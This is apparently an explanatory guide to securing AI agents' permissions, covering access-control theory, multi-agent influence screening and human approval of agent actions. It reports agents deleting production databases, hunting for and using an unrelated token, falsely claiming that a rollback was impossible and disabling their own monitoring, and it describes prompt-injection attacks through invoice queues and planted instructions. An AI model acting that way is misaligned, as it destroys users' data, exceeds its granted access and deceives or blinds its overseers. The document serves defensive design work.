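Computer scientists studied combined permissions long before there were agents. In *Protection in Operating Systems*, Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) modelled a system as a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each file or other object. Each cell lists the rights that the user or program has over the object. Commands can check for certain rights and then add or delete rights, users and objects. A right leaks if some sequence of commands can put it in a cell that lacked it.

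No algorithm can tell, for every permission system, whether a right can leak. The proof builds a permission system that imitates a Turing machine, an idealised computer. Each user stands for one cell of the machine's memory, and the user's rights record what the cell contains. One particular right leaks exactly when the machine reaches its final state, and no algorithm can predict for every machine whether that will happen.

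Harrison and colleagues stressed that people can still prove a particular system safe. *Foundational Results*, a textbook chapter, notes that in the same year Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a system in which the check takes time proportional to the system's size. If no command can create users or objects, an algorithm can always determine whether a system is safe, although it may take impractically long. An agent that can create sub-agents removes that restriction, which is a good reason to forbid sub-agents in any process that grants access.

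*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) reaches a similar result for agents that write and run programs. No algorithm can predict, for every agent, whether it will run a program that behaves like a given dangerous one. If memory and running time are limited, a version of the question can be answered, but again the answer may take too long to compute. The paper also shows that a list of approved tools gives little protection if it includes a general code interpreter, because the agent can pass the dangerous program to the interpreter as data. Emil's lists of permissions are therefore much more useful for agents that cannot run arbitrary code.

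### Roles that exclude each other

Static separation is the usual way to stop one person from holding every permission that a sensitive task needs. An administrator declares two roles mutually exclusive. *Mutual Exclusion of Roles as Means of Implementing Separation of Duty*, by the NIST computer scientist Kuhn (1997), shows how this method can fail.

Suppose nobody may hold both the requester and approver roles, and approving a request takes two permissions, one to open the request and one to issue the access. If a backup role includes one of these permissions and a maintenance role includes the other, a requester who also holds both of those roles can approve requests without holding the approver role.

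Kuhn proved that a system can prevent this by keeping each permission of a mutually exclusive role out of every other role and enforcing the exclusion when an administrator assigns roles. A system with any mutually exclusive roles therefore cannot have a "root" role that includes all the others.

Permissions can also combine over time. *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty* (Li, Bizri and Tripunitara, 2004) gives the example of Bob, who places an order, loses his permission to order and then receives permission to authorise payments. He never holds both permissions at once, but he can authorise payment for his own order. Just-in-time access creates many such opportunities, because an agent's permissions may change with every task. The paper suggests either history-based separation or giving a user new permissions only when that user has no unfinished items.

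None of these rules would have stopped the attack through the queue, because the invoice agent never had permission to grant access. The danger came from what two agents could do together, which is the subject of *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026). In the paper's smallest example, two agents each have one of the two abilities needed for a forbidden outcome, so they can cause it only together. Spera proposes listing the smallest combinations of abilities that lead to a forbidden outcome, then checking whether a group's pooled abilities include any of them. Spera works for a software vendor and has a provisional patent on the method.

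Spera found that 42.6% of 900 recorded tasks from two public test sets included a step that needed several abilities at once. These were ordinary tasks, so the figure shows that such dependencies are common but does not measure how often they are dangerous.

Applied to a whole company, the check would flag every working payment process. Ana, Ben and Carla can together pay a phantom supplier because they need the same three permissions to pay real ones. The check is useful for a group of agents that one attacker could steer together, so Emil needs to know which agents can influence which others.

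### Measuring how far apart two permissions are

In *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, Parisel (2026) proposes a way to check what several agents can do together. "Least autonomy" extends least privilege to what an agent can reach through other agents it can influence.

The method starts with a tree of the organisation's resources. The whole company is the root, at depth 0. Divisions such as Finance and IT are at depth 1, with teams and individual resources below them. The distance between two different resources depends on their lowest common ancestor, the smallest part of the company that contains both:

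distance = m × 2^−(2D+1)

D is the depth of that common ancestor. The multiplier m reflects sensitivity and ranges from 1 to 2, depending on whether a resource involves approving or accessing something and whether confidentiality, integrity or both are at stake. A resource also inherits the sensitivity labels of everything above it in the tree. When two resources have different multipliers, the formula uses the larger.

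Ben's recommendation queue belongs to Finance and the access queue belongs to IT, so only the root contains both. Ben's queue contains confidential prices and leads to payments. If Emil gives it the highest multiplier for that reason, the two queues score 2 × 1/2 = 1.0 as a pair. Ben's queue and the supplier records are both in Finance, one level down, so that pair scores 2 × 1/8 = 0.25. A threshold of 0.5 flags only the first pair.

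| Lowest common ancestor | Score with m = 1 | Score with m = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The whole company (D = 0) | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| A division (D = 1) | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| A team (D = 2) | 0.031 | 0.063 |

Each step down the tree divides the score by four, while sensitivity can at most double it, so where two resources meet in the tree always affects the score more than their sensitivity does. With a threshold of 0.5, the screen flags every pair that spans two divisions and no pair within one, whatever their sensitivity. With a threshold of 0.2, it would also flag pairs within a division if their sensitivity multiplier was at least 1.6.

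### From distance to influence

Parisel then draws a graph of the agents. An arrow runs from one agent to another if two conditions hold:

- The agents have a point of contact. Either one can write to a resource that the other can read, or they can message each other directly.
- The permissions that this contact connects are far enough apart. For a shared resource, Parisel takes the greatest distance between anything the writing agent can write and anything the reading agent can read, and compares it with the threshold.

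Parisel treats direct messages as influence in both directions, because an agent that only receives tasks can still return a result that contains hidden instructions.

The invoice agent can write to the access queue, and the access agent can read it. The invoice agent can also write to Ben's queue in Finance, which is 1.0 away from the access queue in IT. This distance exceeds the 0.5 threshold, so the graph has an arrow from the invoice agent to the access agent.

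An arrow alone may be harmless. Parisel's test for "decision manipulation" checks whether an agent can influence another agent whose approval it needs, directly or through a chain of arrows. The invoice agent can, so the test flags it and its approver before any attacker sends an invoice.

In Parisel's example, one agent writes evidence to a review queue, and another reads it before deciding whether to release something to the first agent. The screen catches the problem even though both agents stay within a separate limit on any one agent's reach. But the connection scores 0.21875, exactly the threshold Parisel chose for the example. With a threshold of 0.22, the graph would have no arrow and the screen would report nothing.

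### What the score leaves out

The formula doesn't determine the threshold, so someone has to choose it. Parisel suggests basing it on the boundaries the organisation wants to protect and recording the reasons. With a poorly chosen threshold, the check can miss the attack in the queue example. If the invoice agent, the access agent and all their resources belonged to Finance, no pair could score more than 0.25. The invoice agent could manipulate the approval just as easily, but a threshold of 0.5 would not flag it.

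The score also depends on how someone draws the tree. If the company moved its IT department into Finance, the pair that scored 1.0 would score 0.25, although neither agent's permissions had changed. Emil can avoid both problems by using a threshold of zero wherever one agent approves another's access. The screen then flags every such pair with a point of contact, however close their resources are.

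Parisel's method is a design-stage screen. It measures possible influence, so an arrow does not show that data has passed between two agents or that one obeys the other. It does not account for time or conditional approvals. It also assigns a distance of zero between reading a file and deleting it, because both actions concern the same resource. Parisel, the sole author, illustrates the method with an invented company and leaves testing how often its warnings are right to future work.

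The list of contacts may be more useful than the scores. Ten agents form only 90 ordered pairs, and for each pair Emil can check what the first agent writes that the second reads. This takes no formula and will uncover most of the queues, shared folders and message channels that reviewing one agent at a time would miss.

### Splitting reading, planning and acting

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, who recommend the Orchestrator, Reader and Actuator roles, also call for strict controls on each handoff between agents. In the queue example, the invoice agent reads outsiders' documents, while the access agent both decides and acts. Splitting the access agent into one agent that decides and another that acts would achieve little if the deciding agent still received the invoice agent's written reasons.

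Emil cannot remove the channel altogether, because an approver has to know what the requester wants. He can restrict what passes through it, and make sure that the evidence for a decision comes from records the requester cannot change. He could replace the two agents with these three roles:

| Role | Can read | Can write | Has no permission to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | Incoming invoices | A form with fixed fields | See orders or request access |
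| Orchestrator | Forms, current orders, delivery records | Requests to the Actuator | Read invoices or grant access |
| Actuator | Requests, order numbers, the supplier behind each invoice | Ben's queue; 15-minute permissions to read one archived order | Read invoices or grant any other access |

The Reader's form accepts an invoice number, an order number, product codes, quantities and amounts. Ordinary software rejects anything else, so the Reader can't use the form to pass on the note about a refund. The Orchestrator compares the form with the order and the delivery, and asks the Actuator to send Ben a recommendation. If it needs an archived order, it sends the Actuator the order number without giving a reason.

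The Actuator can be a short program without a language model that gives the Orchestrator access to an archived order only if the order belongs to the supplier that sent the invoice. The company's upload portal records which supplier's account sent each invoice before any agent reads it, so nothing in the invoice can change that record. The Actuator also has no authority to open bank details, even if an agent asks it to.

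An instruction planted in an invoice can still make the Reader enter the wrong numbers. The Orchestrator might then see another of that supplier's orders for 15 minutes, or send Ben a bad recommendation, which he can check against the records. The attacker could do much more through the original queue.

The three roles need separate accounts, and under Kuhn's rule only the Actuator's role should have permission to open archived orders. The Orchestrator must not be able to create a sub-agent that reads invoices, because the invoice text could then reach the Orchestrator through the sub-agent. An unused request could lapse after a few minutes. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also want a record of who granted what, so the log could link each grant to the form that prompted it.

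Parisel's screen might still flag the new design if Emil includes the Actuator in the graph, because the Orchestrator writes the requests that the Actuator reads and the screen does not account for how little a request can contain. Emil would have to examine the warning and record why he accepts it. He should repeat the check whenever someone adds a tool or a shared folder. If the Reader and the Orchestrator both gained access to a notes file, for example, free text could pass between them again without any change to their roles.

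## Deciding whether an agent may hold administrative rights

The Actuator in the invoice example can let the Orchestrator read an archived order, which is a small administrative right. Emil can accept this because the Actuator is a short program that follows one fixed rule. The decision is harder when a language model chooses which settings, accounts or permissions to change.

Suppose Emil, a company's only IT administrator, wants an agent to maintain the company's servers. He could give the agent no administrative rights, issue a right for one task after a person approves it, let software issue a right for one task under a policy he wrote in advance, or let the agent hold rights all the time. He can choose different arrangements for different tasks. For example, the agent could restart a web server under a policy but be unable to create accounts.

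### The case for each arrangement

An agent without administrative rights can investigate a fault and write out the change it recommends, which Emil then makes himself. An instruction planted in an error message could still lead the agent to give bad advice, but the agent could not change a server itself. Emil also needs no approval software, which could fail. This works well for rare and serious changes, because Emil would have to think them through anyway and typing the commands adds little time. It works badly if he pastes in commands he doesn't understand, because the agent then effectively has his rights and the log records only him.

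Microsoft's incident-response agent shows how sign-off for each task can work. In an example from the company's *User Roles and Permissions*, an engineer asks the agent to fix a configuration problem. The agent drafts a plan but cannot carry it out until a manager with the Administrator role approves it. Engineers with the Standard User role can send the agent requests but cannot approve its actions. Administrators can do both, according to Microsoft's table of roles. A company that wants two people to be involved in every change should therefore check whether one person can request and approve the same change.

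The best argument for sign-off is that the approver judges a particular change to a particular system, whereas a policy writer has to guess which changes will be requested. The value of that judgement depends on how carefully approvers read the requests. Approval should also release a credential the agent didn't have, because an agent that already holds the right might find a way to act without waiting for approval.

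Automatic policies are for cases where waiting for an administrator does harm. Suppose an attacker signs in with Carla's stolen password at three in the morning and starts copying payment records. If Emil sees the alert at seven, the attacker will already have the records. A policy could let the maintenance agent disable an employee's account for a few hours when monitoring software reports a sign-in from an unknown device followed by a large download. Emil still decides when an account should be disabled, but he does so once, in advance, when he has time to test the rule on past alerts. This also helps a company with too few administrators to answer requests at all hours. However, an attacker who learns the trigger can set it off on purpose and lock out the finance team on payday. Emil can reduce this risk by limiting how many accounts the agent may disable in an hour and by excluding his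 own, which he needs to reverse a mistake.

Standing rights make most sense when the system that issues temporary rights might be the one that breaks. If the server that issues credentials crashes, an agent that needs a new credential to restart it cannot get one. Convenience is a weaker argument. When an agent uses a harmless right every few minutes, reissuing it each time adds delay for little benefit. Both arguments support a narrow right, such as restarting one server, but not an administrator account.

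People also forget what they have permanently allowed. Mint's *From OpenAI to Meta Muse, AI agents are making decisions without humans* describes a technology reviewer, Matt Robb, whose Meta Muse agent accepted a $600 offer for his keyboard in September 2026 and gave the buyer his pickup address. Robb had chosen "Always" for a permission but believed Muse would still ask him about offers. Meta said it would make the prompt clearer. An administrator could misread the same option on a server.

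### Two US agencies disagree about human involvement

Officials from two US agencies disagreed about human oversight at a conference in Washington on 21 October 2026 (MeriTalk, 2026). Ajay Phogat, who advises the chief information officer at Customs and Border Protection, said a human always has to be in the loop. Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the Agriculture Department, questioned whether agencies can keep a person involved at every step, given cutbacks and limited contractor support. He preferred to restrict the tools' privileges, monitor them continuously, and let them do the work and report back.

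Rojas said he would not want to give an agent his own privileges or roles because today's models are not mature enough without strong safeguards, so he was not asking for agents with administrative rights. His point about staffing is convincing for ordinary work, since an agent may read hundreds of files a day and a short-staffed agency cannot approve each one. But agents should rarely need to grant a role or delete a backup, so even a small team can approve those actions individually. Phogat's rule is practical for those actions, and Rojas's approach suits most others.

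Monitoring can show that an agent deleted something only after the deletion, a limit that matters more for administrative actions. Felipe Fernandez, a technology chief at the security company Fortinet Federal, told the same conference that employees responsible for an agent need a "kill switch", which would stop further actions but not undo earlier ones. Rojas's arrangement also requires that agents cannot change the monitoring. This is a real concern because OpenAI reported two cases in October 2026 of agents weakening safety monitoring during routine coding work, according to ABC Audio's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

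### What official rules require

The most specific official advice comes from the Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies. They tell organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. They also say that agents must not change their own privileges, and that a person must approve any high-impact action, such as a system reset or the deletion of critical records, before an agent carries it out. An agent's request to delete logs should stay in quarantine until a person has reviewed it.

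The agencies add that designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need approval. An agent that could classify its own actions could call a deletion "routine maintenance" and avoid the approval requirement.

In one scenario, an agent that installs security patches can write anywhere on the company's devices. An insider who doesn't work in IT asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both. It has permission to delete the logs and does not check whether the insider has any authority over them, so the insider does not need to trick it with hidden text. If the agent could write only to program files, it could still install the patch but could not delete the logs.

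This advice rules out both standing rights and automatic policies for high-impact actions, but it does not rule out automatic policies for other actions. The agencies suggest classifying each action by its potential impact, its likelihood and whether someone can reverse it, then choosing safeguards to match. They also recommend starting with restricted access and extending an agent's autonomy in stages, with the option of reducing it after a failure.

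The advice is not binding, and none of the binding rules described earlier determines whether an agent may hold administrative rights. NIST's AC-6 control comes closest, since it covers privileged accounts, but it does not specify whether an agent may have one. The EU AI Act's requirement for human oversight will not usually apply to an agent that maintains an ordinary company's servers. NIST's principles for agent identity favour temporary access but do not ban standing rights. Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published in January 2026, is voluntary too. It recommends that organisations limit what agents can access and require human approval at important points, such as before an irreversible action.

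### What Microsoft lets an agent administer

For many companies, the limits that matter most in practice are the ones their software enforces. Organisations use Microsoft Entra ID to manage accounts and permissions, and its Agent ID feature gives AI agents their own identities. Microsoft does not let anyone assign an agent the role of Global Administrator, which controls almost everything in an organisation's Entra directory; Privileged Role Administrator, which assigns roles; or User Administrator, which manages user accounts.

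Microsoft also blocks agents from receiving some permissions in Microsoft Graph, the interface programs use to reach its services. For example, even an administrator cannot grant an agent full control of all user accounts. Microsoft's reason is that these permissions were designed for human administrators acting with careful intent.

The list of roles that agents may hold is still long. Microsoft says that agents can have only lower-privileged roles, such as reader roles, but its June 2026 list has more than 80 entries, including these:

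| Role open to agents | What it controls |
|---|---|
| Exchange Administrator | The organisation's email system |
| SharePoint Administrator | Its shared documents and sites |
| Billing Administrator | Purchases and subscriptions |
| Customer Lockbox Access Approver | Whether Microsoft's support engineers may see the organisation's data |
| AI Administrator | AI services, including agents' identities |

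The Customer Lockbox approver role is an odd one to offer to an agent. An organisation uses Customer Lockbox so that it can refuse outsiders access to its data. If an agent holds the role, the agent could make that decision while the organisation thinks a human is making it.

The AI Administrator role may be riskier still. Entra Diff's *AI Administrator* (2026), which tracks Microsoft's documentation, shows that the role lets people manage agent identities throughout their lifecycle, as well as policies for consent requests. According to Microsoft's *AI Admin RBAC updates*, people with the role can also manage agents' credentials. If the role gives an agent the same permissions as a person, that agent could take control of other agents.

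Microsoft used to bar agents from holding custom roles, which an organisation assembles from individual permissions. Entra Diff's *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, in a copy from November 2026, records that agents can now hold them, while the most privileged built-in roles remain blocked. Emil therefore has to read the permissions inside a custom role, because its name won't appear on Microsoft's list. The same log describes an optional policy, still in preview, that disables an agent's identity after 90 days without use. It also records that an agent's sponsor, a person who answers for it, can disable the agent but cannot re-enable it. This division is sensible because stopping an agent by mistake usually does less harm than restarting one by mistake.

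Even with these roles blocked, an agent can sometimes use the same powers through individual permissions. In June 2026, the security firm Compass Security reported trying to assign 1,041 permissions to agents. Microsoft's software blocked 97 and allowed 944. Most of the 944 may not be dangerous, but Compass put six of the allowed Microsoft Graph permissions in its most serious category. One of the six allows an agent to assign roles. Compass gave it to an agent and used that agent's identity to make a human account a Global Administrator, a role the agent itself could not hold.

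Compass also found no limits on the roles an agent could hold in Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service. An agent could even be an Owner, with full control of cloud resources. The tests took about two weeks and the product is changing quickly, so Microsoft may have closed some of these gaps. Emil should still ask Saltzer and Schroeder's question about O'Hara, which is whether the agent has a power now and whether it could gain that power by changing who has it.

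### A flaw in the role that manages agents

The people who administer agents can also have more power than anyone intended. Microsoft created the Agent ID Administrator role for people who manage agents' identities. On 24 February 2026, researchers at the security company Silverfort found that someone with only this role could take over identities unrelated to agents.

The flaw involved service principals, the identities that programs use in Entra. According to Silverfort's *Agent ID Administrator scope overreach*, a person with the role could become the owner of almost any program's service principal, add a new credential and sign in as that program. In a demonstration, the researchers took over a service principal that had the Global Administrator role. They think this was possible because Microsoft had built agent identities on top of service principals, so a permission meant for agent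 identities also worked on service principals.

Silverfort reported the flaw on 1 March, and Microsoft finished fixing it on 9 April. Attempts to use the role on identities outside its scope now fail with a "Forbidden" message, according to The Hacker News (2026). Few of Silverfort's customers had assigned the role, which limited the exposure, but about 99% of them had at least one privileged service principal that an attacker could have targeted. Administrators also had little warning, because the Entra screen did not mark the role as privileged, although Microsoft's documentation did.

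The flaw matters even though no agent did anything wrong, because a company could have refused its agents every administrative right and still been exposed through an employee who managed them. Emil should protect the accounts that control agents at least as well as the most powerful account those agents can use.

### Replit: a freeze that existed only in words

Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur, was building an application with Replit's coding agent in July 2025 when the agent deleted his company's live database. He had declared a code freeze, meaning nothing was to change. When Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had "panicked instead of thinking", according to Tom's Hardware.

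The agent had permission to delete production data, the data that a live application uses, while it worked in a development environment. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed this in a post that LatestLY reproduces, and wrote that it "should never be possible". Replit had not separated development databases from production ones, and no software enforced the freeze. Fortune (2025) reports that Masad announced automatic separation of the databases and a planning-only mode in which users could work with the agent without risking live code.

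The agent told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback, which restores an earlier version, was impossible. He tried one anyway and recovered the data. A company that relied on the agent's answer would have given up on data it could have recovered. According to product documentation quoted by The Stack, a rollback covers database changes. Lemkin suspected that the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the option. Nobody has established which, and the agent's remark about panic does not help, because a model can produce a plausible reason for an action whether or not the reason is true.

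### Kiro: an agent with an engineer's permissions

Amazon and the Financial Times disagree about why part of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, failed in December 2025. According to CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*, the newspaper reported that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes and that it chose to "delete and re-create the environment". TechRadar's *AI agents can only be trusted as Junior Engineers* puts the downtime at around 13 hours.

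Amazon attributes the failure to "misconfigured access controls", not AI. It says the interruption affected one service, Cost Explorer, in one of 39 regions, and that no customers contacted it about the problem. Cost Explorer shows customers what they are spending, so the failure did not stop their own systems.

The two accounts mostly agree about permissions. Cord Cutters News' *Amazon Reportedly Blames Humans for AI-Made Code That Broke Amazon’s AWS*, which restates the newspaper's report, says Kiro inherited the permissions of the engineer overseeing it. Major changes normally need approval from several people, but these permissions were broader than Amazon intended and let Kiro delete the environment without it. Amazon also says a role was misconfigured. The missing control was a requirement, enforced by software, that a second person approve the change regardless of the engineer's permissions.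 Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access.

The cause is still disputed. Amazon argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or with a manual change. The permission did allow for that, but it is unclear whether an engineer with the same permission would have chosen to delete a live environment to fix a fault. PC Gamer's *Reports claim an AWS outage last year was caused by an AI* says the newspaper's sources described at least two AWS outages, but Amazon calls the newspaper's claim of a second one "entirely false".

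In March 2026, an internal Amazon briefing described a "trend of incidents" with wide effects and listed AI-assisted changes among the factors, according to a Financial Times report that Fortune (2026) summarises. This suggests Amazon had broader concerns about such changes, but it is not evidence of what caused the December failure. The cause matters less for setting permissions than for Amazon's reputation, because a narrower role would have prevented the deletion whichever explanation is correct.

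### PocketOS: a token in an unrelated file

On 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent using the model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing, when it found that a credential did not match. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the database.

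The agent had no credential for that, so it searched for one and found a token in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but Railway's system also accepted it for deleting production data. A single request deleted the volume without a confirmation step. The backups that PocketOS could see disappeared too, because Railway kept them on the same volume. Crane restored a three-month-old copy, and his customers spent the next morning serving people whose reservations they could no longer find.

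The right in this case was a standing token with access to the whole account. Nobody had decided to give it to the agent. The missing controls were a narrower token, storage that the agent could not read, and a delay before deletion. Railway already delayed volume deletions by 48 hours when they were requested through its website, but not when software requested them directly.

Crane and Railway disagree about whether PocketOS could have used a safer token. Crane writes that every Railway token was in effect all-powerful. In Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab replies that Railway offered tokens limited to one workspace or one project, but admits that its setup process made the broadest kind the easiest to create. Both may be partly right, because the limits Abdelwahab lists for ordinary tokens restrict where a token works, while Crane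 wanted limits on what it can do. A token for changing domains on a live service has to work in production, so limiting where it worked might not have prevented the deletion.

Crane published his post before anyone knew whether Railway could recover the data. Railway did recover it, and Tom's Hardware reports that the company extended the 48-hour delay to requests from software. Railway now also delays the deletion of backups. Crane also blames Cursor, because the agent had been told in writing not to run destructive commands. Those instructions failed in the same way as Lemkin's freeze.

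Because of the PocketOS case, Emil needs to check more than the rights he granted the maintenance agent. The agent effectively holds every credential it can find and use, so he also needs to search its files for other credentials.

In October 2026, an agent with access to a production server reportedly deleted a finished season of a television show weeks before its release, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*. Mint reports that METR, a group that evaluates AI models, had recorded 44 cases by May 2026 in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. Nobody has counted the administrative tasks that agents completed without trouble, so these cases show which controls fail but not how often.

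### A procedure for choosing

Emil can choose an arrangement for each right by asking whether it lets the agent change permissions, whether its effects can be undone, and how far they reach, in that order. Permissions come first because an agent that can change them can grant itself any right Emil withholds because of the other two questions.

1. **Could the agent use this right to increase anyone's access, or to change credentials, approval rules, monitoring or logs?** If so, the agent does not get the right. It can draft the change for a person to make.
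2. **Could someone fully undo the action before it did serious harm, using something the agent cannot touch?** If not, a person signs off each use.
3. **How much could go wrong if the agent made the same mistake many times in a row?** If the damage could spread beyond one small system or a few people, a person signs off. Otherwise a policy can issue the right automatically, with a limit on how often.
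4. **Would temporary access fail when the agent needs it most?** Emil should consider standing access only if the right already qualifies for an automatic policy and the answer here is yes.

Disabling Carla's account at three in the morning passes the first question because it only removes access. Emil can restore the account when he wakes up, and a cap on the number of accounts limits the action's reach. An automatic policy is therefore reasonable, even though the action is administrative.

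The procedure gives different answers for restarting a server, deleting a backup and granting a role:

| Action | Increases access? | Can someone undo it? | Reach | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart one of several web servers | No | Yes, within minutes | A few interrupted visits | Automatic policy, at most twice an hour |
| Restart the only payment server | No | Not always, if it interrupts a payment run | All suppliers due to be paid | Human sign-off |
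| Delete a backup | No | No, unless the system delays deletion | Everything the backup protects | Human sign-off, then a 48-hour delay |
| Grant a role | Yes | The role, but not what its holder did with it | Everything the role opens | No right; a person makes the change |

Whether an agent may restart a server without sign-off depends on the server. If the company has several web servers, the others can handle visitors while one restarts, and waiting for Emil would only prolong a fault. Without the limit of two restarts an hour, an agent that misreads the problem might restart the server all night. The payment server needs sign-off because an interruption could leave the company unsure which payments went out. A company that strictly follows the guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners might require sign-off for both, since they list system resets among the actions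 that need a human check when mistakes would be serious.

Nothing stops working when an agent deletes a backup, so a mistake can go unnoticed until the company needs the data. Deletion is also rarely urgent, because the agent can warn Emil days before storage fills up. After he approves a deletion, the storage system should keep the backup for another 48 hours, and the agent must not be able to shorten that period. Emil should also make sure the agent cannot delete the original data, because two deletions that look harmless separately could leave nothing to restore. He doesn't need an agent for routine clean-up, since the storage system can remove old backups on a fixed schedule.

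Granting a role may not be fully reversible. Emil can withdraw it in seconds, but by then its holder may have copied files, created another account or given a role to someone else. The maintenance agent can prepare the request, with the person's name, the reason and an expiry date, and Emil can grant it from his own account. If Emil wants the role himself, Farah should decide, since she covers for him on permissions. The Actuator can keep its small power to grant access, since no language model decides how to use it.

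The maintenance agent may still be unable to repair a fault one night because it lacks the necessary role. It should then wake Emil. If the company can't wait for him, it needs a second administrator on call. The cost of employing that person measures the company's staff shortage more fairly than the number of approvals it would like to avoid.

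## Setting up human approval of agent actions

Emil's maintenance agent now needs a person's sign-off before it deletes a backup or restarts the payment server. Software can make the agent wait for an answer, but making sure the person notices bad requests is harder. Experiments from 2026 suggest that people often miss them.

### Who sets the list and who approves

Emil, not the agent, decides which actions need approval, and he keeps the list where the agent can't edit it. He should describe each action by its effect. "Anything that removes a backup" covers a storage command, a script and a button on a website, while an entry naming one command covers only that command. Some requests won't clearly match any entry. In uncertain cases, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that agents stop by default and ask a person.

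The approver should understand what the action will do and should not be the person who gave the agent the task. Carla is a good choice to approve restarts of the payment server because she knows whether a payment run is under way. Emil can approve deletions that the agent proposes during routine maintenance, but if he told the agent to free up space, Farah should decide. Each approver needs a stand-in, and a request that nobody answers should lapse.

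### What the approver sees

Many approval prompts show a command without explaining its effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. Of the 290 problem reports in that study, 31 involved uninformative prompts and 80 involved users who had let the agent approve everything automatically.

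An exact description of an agent's next action can still omit the context an approver needs to judge it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A planted instruction makes the agent copy raw invoice rows into report.csv, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so the approver can see the problem only by comparing the file's contents with the user's original restriction.

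Hossain and colleagues tested four screens on 80 volunteers. Each volunteer used one screen and judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's restrictions.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
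| Those details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The further gain from rearranging it could be chance, since the estimate ranges from about 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. When a violation depended on several linked steps, people approved 7 of 30 requests with each of the two fuller screens.

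For a backup, Emil's screen could show the task he set, the exact backup, and a sentence such as "After this, the oldest copy you can restore is from 1 November." Software should compile these facts from its own records, because a hijacked agent would write a reassuring description. Those records can also be incomplete. In a separate test, Hossain and colleagues' monitoring software flagged 107 of 120 violations, and an approver would have seen no sign of the ones it wrongly classified as safe.

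### Tying the approval to one action

When the agent asks to delete a backup, the enforcement point holds the call and sends its exact details to an approval service. If Emil agrees, the service stores a record like this:

```
approval:     AP-2207
action:       delete_backup
target:       server-3/2026-09-01
requested_by: maintenance-agent
approved_by:  emil
uses:         1
expires:      2026-12-08T10:15Z
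```

The enforcement point then compares the held call with the record. If the agent has changed the target in the meantime, the two don't match and the call fails. If they match, the broker releases the credential for that deletion and the storage system starts its 48-hour delay.

The agent must not be able to create this record. If Emil could approve by replying "yes" to an email, an agent with access to his mailbox could send the reply. An agent that controls his browser while he is signed in could click the approval button. Text in the agent's context saying that Emil has agreed is not proof, since it might come from a planted instruction. Emil should therefore approve from an account and a device that the agent cannot use, ideally with a physical security key.

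*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) argues for keeping active approvals in a separate store that the agent cannot modify. An agent can change its files and memory, and restoring an earlier session removes part of its history. If that history held the only record that an approval had been used, the approval could look unused after the restore.

The expiry time matters because circumstances change. The September backup may be unnecessary at ten o'clock, but by the afternoon Emil may have found that the newer ones are damaged. A 15-minute limit makes the agent ask again. Just before deleting the old backup, the software should also check that a newer one works.

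### How a retry can use one approval twice

A single-use token may not stop an agent from repeating an approved action. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan et al., 2026) describes a user who approves one $500 transfer. The agent receives a single-use token and the transfer succeeds, but the confirmation is lost. The agent treats the transfer as failed and requests it again. Because the first token has been spent, the system issues a new one, and a second transfer brings the total to $1,000.

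Agents often repeat a request when they don't know whether the first one succeeded. Xu and colleagues tested models from three families on 10,152 simulated high-risk actions with uncertain outcomes, and the agents repeated the request in 39.8% of them. The rate was 58% after a lost confirmation and 46% after a timeout. Progent, which checks whether a call is allowed but not how many times the user approved it, let every repeat through in a related test.

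Xu and colleagues solve this by counting uses of the approval instead of uses of the token. The system reserves the approval before it sends anything, so two copies of an agent cannot both use it. Every retry then carries the same identifier, as Zhou and Zhang also recommend. A payment service that receives the identifier twice returns the first result without paying again. This method prevented every duplicate in the tests, but it relies on the payment service recognising repeated identifiers.

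Some services don't, or they forget an identifier after a while. Marla and Bhatnagar (2026), in *Permission to Retry*, compared four ways of recovering from an interruption, using 42 simulated refund cases on each of two workflow systems. The results were the same on both:

| What the software does after an interruption | Cases handled correctly, of 42 |
|---|---|
| Sends the request again under the old approval | 30 |
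| Checks that the agent still has permission, then sends again | 36 |
| Sends again with the same identifier | 31 |
| Looks up what happened and does not send again | 42 |

In six of the 42 cases, looking up the outcome did not show whether the refund had gone through. The software passed these cases because it kept the approval reserved instead of guessing. Even when a search finds no refund, the first request may still be on its way. For a real payment, Carla would have to ask the bank. Marla and Bhatnagar wrote both the recovery methods and the program that scored them, so someone else needs to confirm the perfect score.

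### How often people catch a bad request

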